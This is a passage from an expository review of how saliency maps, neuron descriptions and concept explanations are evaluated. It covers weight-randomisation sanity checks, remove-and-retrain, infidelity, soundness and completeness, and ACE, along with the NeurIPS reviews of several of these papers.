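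In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input makes a saliency map reflect the input's structure, regardless of the model's weights. They also found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text classifiers.

### When the right map does not change

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that the correct maps for a trained network and a random one may not differ, as the weight test assumes they do. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights that digit, but an untrained network may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the image to respond to. The similarity between the two maps is then due more to the images than to the saliency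 method.

To separate the two, they designed tasks in which the right map was known and an untrained network was unlikely to produce it. In one, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group, which included espresso. The trained network got about 77% of new pairs right. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both pictures for a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both methods again highlighted the right object and passed.

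Yona and Greenfeld used planted answers, which the original tests lacked, although they judged the maps by eye. Their results show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. They don't fully explain the original results, because the plain gradient's maps changed on the same images and networks where Guided Backprop's did not. If the images alone had caused Guided Backprop to fail, the plain gradient should have failed too.

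In 2018, Reviewer 3 proposed comparing the weight randomization test with tests that mask the salient parts of an image, to see whether they would agree. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), by Binder, Weber and colleagues, started from that comparison. They took 1,000 ImageNet photos, blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. In this version of the masking test, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backprop had done worse than both in the weight randomization test. Noise is a likely reason for the difference.

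Binder and colleagues traced the conflict partly to the way the weight test measures similarity. For two patches *A* and *B*, one factor of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the patches vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies, and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which the weight test counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are very noisy, so they get much of this credit without earning it.

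The 2018 reviewers missed that a method that drew only noise would pass the test. Reviewer 1 even described the gradient maps of the randomised networks as "appropriately noisy". The problem was visible in the paper's own control, where random noise had almost exactly zero similarity to the real maps. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took this result as a sign that high scores were meaningful.

The other part of the explanation is the order of randomisation. Suppose the lower layers of a network do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake. The layers above then receive no information about the lake, so the output can't depend on it, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases, but the weight test would penalise it for doing so. Binder and colleagues also proved that highly active units tend to keep dominating the output when the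 weights above them are random. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unaltered, and its class scores still resembled the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomised one of its layers. Reviewer 1 came close to this objection in 2018 by asking what would happen if the layers were randomised in the opposite order, but gave no reason to prefer either order.

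Several of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, a method that benefits from their argument. They concede that their deletion test has faults, since blurred patches make unnatural images and a different way of removing pixels gives different results, but their argument about noise does not depend on that test. They recommend keeping the weight test to check whether the weights affect a map at all, but not using it to rank methods that pass.

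### A named metric and its repairs

By 2020, the test had become a named metric, as Reviewer 1 had wanted. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reported that its maps passed the "Model Parameter Randomization Test", or MPRT, because they became less similar as more layers were randomised. Researchers had also begun to optimise for it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods, LRP and gradient × input, so that they consider a pixel's scores for every label, not just the chosen one, and set irrelevant pixels to zero. The modified methods pass the tests, but the paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the maps. Passing had become a selling point, and adding a sanity check to one 2019 submission raised the reviewers' confidence.

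Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing networks, which removes much of the noise. With this change, gradient methods did considerably worse, while Guided Backprop hardly changed. This supports Binder and colleagues, although the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

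The efficient version does without similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes their entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins, and measures how much this rises after complete randomisation:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\text{random network})-\xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

If 80% of a map's scores fall in one bin and 20% in another, its entropy is 0.50. If randomising the network makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and *q* is 0.39. This assumes that a randomised network should produce a more disorderly map. It avoids rewarding noise directly, because the entropy of an already noisy map has little room to rise.

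Under this version, Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat GradCAM or a form of LRP, which is hard to accept from a test of faithfulness.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of all three tests from 0 to 1, according to whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In each of 16 combinations of network, images and methods, at least one repaired version scored higher than the original, though often by less than the variation between runs. No score was above 0.74. A test that is reliable in this sense can also still be consistently biased.

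Their most damaging result for the test's original purpose is that every saliency method they tested changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version that Binder and colleagues had recommended. Reviewer 1 had warned that the test could identify only bad explanations, and the version its critics think defensible rejected none of the ten established methods in this comparison. The test is therefore mainly useful for catching gross failures, such as a new method that amounts to an edge detector or a programming error that disconnects a map from the network.

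Researchers still use the randomisation test in roughly its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the network from the top down and compares maps by absolute rank correlation, although Sundararajan and Taly explained in 2018 what goes wrong when the signs of the attributions are dropped.

### Checking the scores given to neuron explanations

The idea behind the tests works better when researchers know what effect the damage should have. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied it to a different type of explanation, a short text describing what activates a single unit of a network. Researchers score such descriptions with many different metrics, and the paper tested those metrics. This account uses the published ICML paper in place of its review thread.

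The introductory example is a neuron that is active for pets. Out of six photos, it responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall is the share of photos that fit a description, out of those that activate the neuron. Precision is the share that activate the neuron, out of those that fit the description. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photos that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

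| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "dog". Only IoU singles out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They start with a good description and a list of the inputs it fits. In the missing labels test, they delete a random half of the list, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a description perfectly. A metric passed only if this happened more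 than 90% of the time in every test.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds). Recall never fell when the researchers added labels. In a very common form of human study, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether a description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that such a study measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron however many people took part.

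Many of the other failures come from neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron responds to 5 images out of 10,000 and the description fits those 5 plus 5 wrong ones, its accuracy is still 99.95%, because it correctly excludes the other 9,990. Its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. The choice of inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. In the extra labels tests on real neurons, correlation fell 99.9% of the time when the inputs were a fair sample, but only 60% of the time when half of them were chosen because they activated the neuron most strongly. Researchers had used such sampling to evaluate descriptions of language-model neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

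These tests, too, can only rule metrics out, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. But they could go further than the saliency researchers because they knew the correct descriptions of some neurons. A neuron in a classifier's final layer is meant to detect one class, such as "goldfish". They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0. Correlation scored 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, compared with 0.67 for recall.

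The metrics that passed generally did better, but sometimes only slightly. IoU and the F1-score got 0.81, and precision, which had failed the missing labels test, got 0.80. Final-layer neurons are also the easiest to describe, since training pushes each one towards a class that people have already named. A neuron in the middle of a network may respond to several unrelated things or to something with no name, so there may be no correct description for a metric to rank highest.

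## Remove-and-retrain and infidelity, reviewed in 2019

Randomising a network's weights can reveal that a saliency map doesn't depend on them, but it can't show that a map marks the right pixels. A deletion test comes closer, because it checks whether the classifier relies on the pixels that a map scores highest. In 2019, NeurIPS accepted two papers that tried to improve on this test. One proposed remove-and-retrain, which retrains the classifier after the deletion, and the other proposed infidelity, which checks whether a map's scores predict how far the output falls. NeurIPS published three reviews and a meta-review for each paper.

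### What deletion does to an image

Researchers have to replace a deleted pixel with something, usually grey or the dataset's average colour. An image full of grey specks is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of the image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photo with a constant value. A classifier trained on ordinary photos got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. A new classifier trained on photos altered in the same way got 63.5% right, compared with 76.7% for classifiers trained and tested on intact photos. So of the 76 points the first classifier lost, about 63 came from its unfamiliarity with altered photos and only 13 from missing information.

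Their solution was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They train a classifier, compute a saliency map for every training and test image, and replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then train a new classifier from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The replacement colour appears throughout training, so the new classifier can learn to ignore it. If accuracy is still low, the map presumably picked out pixels containing information that the rest of the image lacks.

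The researchers first tested remove-and-retrain on artificial data built so that only 4 of the 16 inputs mattered, so they knew the best and worst possible rankings of the inputs. Without retraining, even the worst ranking seemed to work, because deleting inputs in that order still lowered accuracy. The rankings came out in the right order only when the researchers retrained the model.

### Maps that did worse than random

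The main experiments used ImageNet (1.28 million training photos) and two smaller collections, Birdsnap (47,386 photos of birds) and Food 101 (75,750 photos of food). Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. They also included two controls that don't use the classifier, random scores and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector). The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy is a better result for the method.

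| Source of the scores | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Random scores | 38.1% | 68.4% | 63.5% |
| Sobel filter | 44.3% | 69.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8% | 75.7% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 12.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
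| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 9.2% | 15.7% | 10.4% |

Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every level of removal, but their figures contain a small exception. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backprop reduced accuracy slightly more than random removal on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy was 58.5% with Guided Backprop and 60.1% with random removal.

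SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, often made the results worse. When the 90% of pixels that gradient-based SmoothGrad ranked most important were removed from Birdsnap photos, a new classifier still got 65.0% right, almost as many as with intact photos, so the lowest-ranked pixels were enough to recognise most of the birds.

The signs of the scores probably explain part of this. A negative score means that a pixel counts against the predicted label, and the researchers ranked scores from the most positive to the most negative. The last 10% of pixels left in the image therefore had the most negative scores, and these pixels may be among the most influential. When the researchers removed the signs by squaring the scores before ranking them, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did slightly better than random. Although dropping the signs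 had distorted the results of the 2018 randomisation tests, keeping them here made these three methods look worse, and none of the reviewers mentioned it.

Squaring alone doesn't explain why the last two methods in the table, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, succeeded. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, and another has 1 in both. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, so the second pixel ranks higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. On real photos, these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues left the explanation to future research.

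### What the ROAR reviewers disputed

The NeurIPS page for *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the conference title of the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) paper, has three reviews with very different complaints. Reviewer 2 called the idea "simple, original, and clever" but asked what ROAR measures. People use a saliency map to learn how a particular model makes its decisions, but ROAR trains many new models and measures those, so it does not test whether the map is faithful to the original model.

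The same reviewer asked whether ROAR would penalise an accurate map of a biased model, such as a digit classifier that uses only a giveaway in the corner of the image. It would. Suppose that snow and muzzle are each enough to identify a wolf, and that a classifier uses only the snow. A faithful map marks the snow. ROAR removes it, the new classifier learns to use the muzzle, and accuracy might stay at 95%. If a map wrongly marked the muzzle as well, the new classifier would have neither cue, accuracy might fall to 50%, and ROAR would rate that map higher. This is a serious fault, because finding such biases is one of the main reasons to use saliency maps. *GANMEX* (2020), a later paper on image explanations that also used ROAR, similarly treats the result as an indication of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

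Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem in an appendix. If the answer is "A or D" and a very simple model reads only one of the two, random scores can beat the best possible ones. They say ROAR remains valid for deep networks because those allow every input to contribute. But a deep network can learn to ignore a cue it doesn't need, as in Reviewer 2's example. The conference version's conclusion still presents the results as relevant wherever the accuracy of an "explanation of model behavior" is paramount.

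Reviewer 1 objected to the paper's treatment of human studies. The 2018 workshop version says that such studies test whether a ranking is meaningful to people, and warns that an explanation that looks trustworthy may not be reliable. The reviewer replied that researchers also ask people to use explanations to do tasks, which gives better evidence of whether an explanation describes the model. The reviewer also wondered whether a person must interpret an explanation at some point before anyone can call a model interpretable.

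The reviewer was right that human studies can use tasks with a correct answer, such as forward simulation, but that doesn't make them a substitute for ROAR. Hooker and colleagues distinguished whether an explanation is meaningful to people from whether it is accurate, and set out to test only accuracy. Success on a human task would not have established accuracy, because an explanation can help users without reflecting how the model decides, as Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighting system does.

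Reviewer 1 also noticed that the paper used ROAR to evaluate saliency methods without really evaluating ROAR. The reviewer accepted this because the paper was well motivated and the field had no consensus about what such a test should do. This was generous, because the paper checked ROAR against a known answer only on the artificial data with 16 inputs. Images differ from that data in an important respect, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

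Reviewer 3 at first considered the negative results the main drawback. ROAR could not separate most of the methods, and the reviewer wrote that this "severely hampered" the significance of the work. The reviewer would change the score only if the authors fixed the method so that it had "empirical value". After the discussion, Reviewer 3 raised the score but maintained the concerns and said that the other reviewers shared them to different degrees. Reviewer 1 ended up "not quite as enthusiastic as before" but still considered 7 a good rating.

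According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers discussed the paper "extensively and controversially". The area chair thought the simple metric and the results would interest the conference audience, but asked for significant changes to the exposition and a clearer account of what was new. The area chair also asked for a mention of recursive feature elimination, a much older technique of repeatedly training a model and discarding its least useful inputs. The conference version cites a classic paper on the technique.

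Reviewer 3 had recommended a comparison with the ordinary deletion test. The conference version includes one, although the workshop version had already compared classifiers with and without retraining. Reviewer 3 had also recommended one experiment with a coarse method such as GradCAM, which marks large smooth regions, and Reviewer 1 had suggested the same method. Both suspected that ROAR might respond to the style of a map as well as to its accuracy. The conference version has no experiment with a coarse method.

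### Whether a negative result counts against a test

When several methods score equally poorly in an evaluation, either the methods are poor or the evaluation can't be used to separate good methods from bad ones. Reviewer 3 suspected that the evaluation was at fault. Reviewer 1 disagreed, arguing that ROAR is only one way to analyse explanations and doesn't need to reveal the differences between all of them.

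A negative result alone is a weak reason to reject an evaluation paper. If reviewers accepted only tests that established methods pass, researchers would have an incentive to design lenient tests, and the field would not learn when its methods fail. But reviewers can reasonably ask for evidence that the test could have had a different result, and Hooker and colleagues had some. The rankings on the artificial data came out in the right order, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 11%, so ROAR can separate methods by more than 50 points on real photos.

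Neither result shows that the gradient fails because it is inaccurate. The gradient tends to pick scattered pixels, and a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. If a map correctly marks a bird's wing but selects only every other pixel of it, the retrained classifier can still recognise the wing, and ROAR gives the map a worse score. A map that selects the whole wing scores better, even if the original classifier used only part of it. Reviewer 3's more specific worry about style was therefore a better objection than the complaint about negative results.

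### Later tests of ROAR

Later experiments supported the two reviewers who had asked about GradCAM. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), GradCAM was among the best methods on ROAR and scored well above Integrated Gradients. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, because testing 8 methods at 5 levels of removal with 3 repeats took 120 training runs, too many to run on ImageNet.

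GradCAM might have done well because its maps are accurate. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which introduces a saliency method called InputIBA, reports a more telling experiment. On CIFAR-10, InputIBA did slightly worse than GradCAM and another method with smooth maps. The researchers suspected smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed InputIBA's maps, and the difference almost disappeared. Smoothing uses no information about the classifier, so it cannot have added any to the maps.

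*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes this a general criticism. It reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a later variant that avoids retraining. The subtitle refers to the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A test of faithfulness therefore shouldn't systematically reward blurring. The paper also lists more than a dozen studies that had used ROAR as a benchmark or built new metrics on it.

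*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that the retrained classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map removes a bird completely, it leaves a bird-shaped grey patch, and a classifier trained on thousands of such patches may learn to recognise them. Retraining teaches the classifier that the colour grey is meaningless, but the classifier can still use the arrangement of the grey pixels. Low accuracy after retraining is therefore fairly good evidence that a map removed useful information from the dataset, but high accuracy is much harder to interpret because the classifier may have used a neighbouring pixel, a second cue or the shape of the grey patch.

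### Infidelity

The other paper avoids the objection about new models by keeping the original one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, treat an explanation Φ as a list of scores that should predict what happens when someone changes the input. If *I* is the amount subtracted from each feature, the scores predict a fall of *I*·Φ in the output, which is each change multiplied by its score and added up. The actual fall is $f(x)-f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the two:

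$$\text{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Take the model $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 4, and remove one feature at a time with equal probability.

| Feature removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by scores (3, 1) | Fall predicted by scores (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
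| Average squared gap | | 0 | 1 |

The scores (3, 1) have an infidelity of 0, and (2, 2) have an infidelity of 1. But the result depends on which changes the researcher chooses. If the only change is to remove both features together, the output falls by 4, as both sets of scores predict, so both have an infidelity of 0.

Yeh and colleagues use this dependence to prove that several existing methods are each optimal for a particular kind of change. The gradient is optimal for very small changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values are optimal when whole features are removed in the proportions used by game theorists. For a single change from the input to a fixed reference, any method is optimal if its scores add up to the total fall, as they do in Integrated Gradients. This is a useful way to organise the methods, but infidelity can't show which is best until someone has decided which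 changes matter.

For images, Yeh and colleagues proposed removing random squares, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when the neighbouring pixels remain. (This is also a good reason to doubt ROAR's results for scattered maps.) They then computed the explanation with the lowest infidelity for such changes and called it Square. On CIFAR-10, Square had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They say they expected this, since Square directly minimises infidelity.

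Even an optimal explanation can have an infidelity above zero. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if it sees snow or a muzzle and 0 if it sees neither, and that the researcher removes the snow, the muzzle or both with equal probability. The output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. The best scores are 1/3 for each feature, which predict falls of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the infidelity is 1/9. It can't reach zero because adding up scores can't represent "or".

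Keeping the original model also brings back the problem ROAR was meant to solve. The classifier has to process images with missing squares, which it never saw in training. Low infidelity shows that the scores predict how the classifier behaves on damaged images, but its reasons for a decision about an intact image may differ. None of the three reviewers raised this problem, although NeurIPS accepted ROAR in the same year.

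### Sensitivity and smoothing

Yeh and colleagues also measure how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores for any input *y* within a small distance *r* of *x*:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Low sensitivity is desirable but not sufficient. A method that always returns the scores (2, 2) has a sensitivity of 0 for every model. Yeh and colleagues point this out, so they recommend reducing sensitivity only when infidelity also falls.

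Smoothing often lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. On MNIST, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image reduced its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, smoothing reduced the infidelity of a version of the gradient only from 0.25 to 0.24. Square had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet but also the highest sensitivity, so which method is best can depend on the measure used.

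A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which smoothing lowers infidelity. It says that the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most the average infidelity of the explanations nearby, multiplied by

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's behaviour varies little between neighbouring inputs, compared with the errors of the explanations. $C_2$ is small if those errors tend to cancel out. The published theorem allows $C_1$ to be as large as $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, but the denominator is negative whenever $C_1$ exceeds 1/4. The theorem would then put a negative upper limit on an average of squares, which is impossible, so the argument can apply only when $C_1$ is below 1/4.

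### A human study with a known answer

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers. For the first, the image always matched the caption. For the second, they replaced the image with a random one 60% of the time, so that only the caption was reliable. They confirmed the difference by showing each classifier one half alone. The first got 90% right from the image and 50% from the caption, and the second got 50% from the image and 98% from the caption.

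Sixteen people then saw explanations of both classifiers and said whether each relied on the image or the caption. Guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The participants' task had a planted answer, but the winning method had a large advantage. The researchers computed its explanations for changes that remove either the left or the right half of the picture, which were the two options participants had to choose between. The other three methods scored individual pixels without using those options. Among these three, infidelity fell by more than a third while correct answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The study shows that an explanation fitted to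 a question can help people answer it, but provides little evidence about whether lower infidelity helps in general.

### What the infidelity reviewers wanted

All three reviews on NeurIPS's page for *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) praise the experiments. Reviewer 1 found the evidence compelling and cited the better-looking maps, the human accuracy and an example picture from the caption experiment, which the reviewer called "particularly striking". Reviewer 2, in a three-sentence review, said the human evaluations validated the measures well. Neither noted that the best-performing explanation had been fitted to the question participants were asked.

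Reviewer 1 nevertheless considered the work incremental. The reviewer asked what happens to the formula for the optimal explanation when only one change is possible, since the formula then requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse. The published version suggests a substitute for the inverse in this case. Reviewer 1 also noticed that a proposition presented it as necessary for optimal infidelity that an explanation add up to the total fall, but did not show that this was sufficient. The published version states that the two conditions are equivalent. The reviewer asked whether anyone could estimate $C_1$ and $C_2$ in the smoothing theorem in practice, but called the theorem sound.

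Reviewer 1 also questioned whether the comparison was fair to the baselines. The appendix suggested that a good smoothing radius was around 1, but the experiments used 0.2, so the smoothed methods might have done better with more careful tuning. The reviewer later thanked the authors for their response on this point.

Reviewer 3 admitted limited knowledge of metrics for explanations. The reviewer thought infidelity and sensitivity were highly correlated, and so doubted that improving both at once was important. The method that always returns (2, 2) is a counterexample, because it has a sensitivity of 0 and an infidelity of 1 in the example above. Reviewer 3 still judged the empirical evaluation strong.

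According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the author response "on adding sanity check and others" had increased the reviewers' confidence. The meta-review doesn't specify the check, and the published paper contains two experiments called sanity checks. In one, Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity using the input changes for which they had proved SHAP optimal, and confirmed that SHAP scored best. This closely matches Reviewer 1's request for experiments on the paper's optimality claims. The experiment is a useful check on the proofs and the code, but it would succeed even if SHAP gave a misleading account of every network.

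The other was the weight test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Yeh and colleagues applied by randomising only the last layer of a network. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlations between maps from before and after randomisation were 0.10 to 0.18, and Yeh and colleagues reported that every method passed. When the signs were dropped, the correlation was 0.28 for Square and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the other methods. None of the reviewers asked for this test in the published reviews. If this was the test that reassured them, it ruled out only a gross failure.

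The meta-reviewer asks the authors to consider Reviewer 2's comment on the benefits of explanations that don't score features, but the published review contains no such comment.

### Soundness

Deletion tests have another weakness, which is that a suitable mask can make a classifier favour a wrong label. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a photo of a bird to which a classifier gave a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". They then searched for a mask that would raise the probability of "frog" by keeping some of the photo's pixels and turning the rest grey. The probability rose to 0.71, averaged over different numbers of visible pixels. This suggests that a mask can preserve the label "bird" without proving that the visible pixels caused that label. The arrangement of the grey pixels can itself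 carry a signal, much as it can in ROAR.

Gupta and colleagues borrowed two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. Let *f* be the probability that the classifier gives a label on the full image, and *g* its average probability as the pixels appear in the order of the map's scores. Leaving out the thresholds for very small probabilities, the definitions are

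$$\text{completeness}=\min\left(\frac{g}{f},1\right),\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\left(\frac{f}{g},1\right)$$

For one photo, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67. A map with *g* = 0.43 has a completeness of 0.64, because the pixels it selects don't fully support the label. A map with *g* = 0.70 has a completeness of 1 and a soundness of 0.96. The frog mask has a soundness of almost 0. Earlier deletion tests scored maps higher for a high *g* on the predicted label and didn't cover the other labels.

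Researchers had penalised ragged masks largely because smooth ones looked more natural to people. Gupta and colleagues found that the penalty also improves soundness, which justifies it without relying on plausibility. But measuring completeness and soundness can't resolve every dispute about a map. If snow and muzzle are each enough for "wolf" and neither suggests another animal, maps of either can be both complete and sound, and the scores can't be used to tell which one the classifier used on the full photo. Li and colleagues (2023) also proposed measures of soundness and completeness, after identifying shortcomings in existing tests of faithfulness.

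In 2022, the four NeurIPS reviewers of Gupta and colleagues' paper were positive. One praised the decision to avoid human judges, because people tend to check whether a map fits their own idea of an object, which may not match the model's representation. ROAR's Reviewer 1 had argued nearly the opposite three years earlier. The same 2022 reviewer asked for code, a discussion of limitations, and related work including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The published version discusses that paper, links to code and reports that randomising the weights makes the new method's maps incoherent. Another reviewer found no major weakness but said the subject was somewhat outside their area. None of the four asked for a test on images whose correct map was already known.

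## Human studies of automatic concepts and feature visualisations

A saliency map explains one image, so someone who wants to know what a network has learned in general has to look at many maps and guess what they have in common. To show this more directly, some researchers collect image fragments that a network seems to rely on for a whole class, such as the wheels of police vans, and call each collection a concept. Others synthesise feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate one part of a network. People have to interpret the pictures in both cases, so some studies measured whether people agree about what a picture shows, and others measured whether it helps them predict what the network will do.

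### How ACE finds concepts

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It extends TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a 2018 method for measuring how much a concept matters when a network recognises a class. TCAV users have to think of a concept, such as stripes, and collect pictures of it, so they can test only the concepts that occur to them. ACE instead takes candidate concepts from photos of the class.

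The researchers start with 50 photos of one class and cut each photo up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that a segment may contain anything from a texture to a whole object. They resize the segments, pass them through the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3, and record the activity in one of its later layers. They then sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activity and keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster. They drop clusters that come from only a few photos, because a patch of grass in a single photo of a police van, for example, is not a concept of that class.

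Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept. Its segments define a direction $v_C$ that points towards the layer's typical activity for that concept. For each photo of the class, the researchers calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of photos for which it would:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X:\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v_C>0\}|}{|X|}$$

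Here *X* is the set of photos, *a*(*x*) is the layer's activity for photo *x*, and *h* computes the class score from that activity. If a step towards "police logo" raises the "police van" score for 45 of 50 photos, the logo's TCAV score is 0.9. The size of each rise doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo scores 1.

### Intruders and names

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted concepts to be meaningful (different people understand them in similar ways), coherent (the examples of a concept look alike) and salient (they matter to the prediction). They tested meaning and coherence on people and salience on the network.

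Thirty participants took an intruder test to check whether ACE's concepts were coherent. In each question, they saw six images and picked the one that was conceptually different. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand for an existing dataset. Participants got 99% right with ACE's concepts and 97% right with the hand-labelled ones. The hand-labelled concepts are a good control, but the test may have been too easy to separate good concepts from mediocre ones. Both scores are nearly perfect, and ACE had already discarded the segments that fitted each cluster least well.

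In the naming test, 30 participants saw four segments of the same concept and four random segments from photos of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. Participants then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Such answers count as agreement in the 77% figure, although they imply different explanations. A network that relies on faces would struggle with people seen from behind, but one that relies on whole figures might not. The naming test also had no hand-labelled concepts for comparison, so the 56% figure is hard to interpret.

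### What the network used

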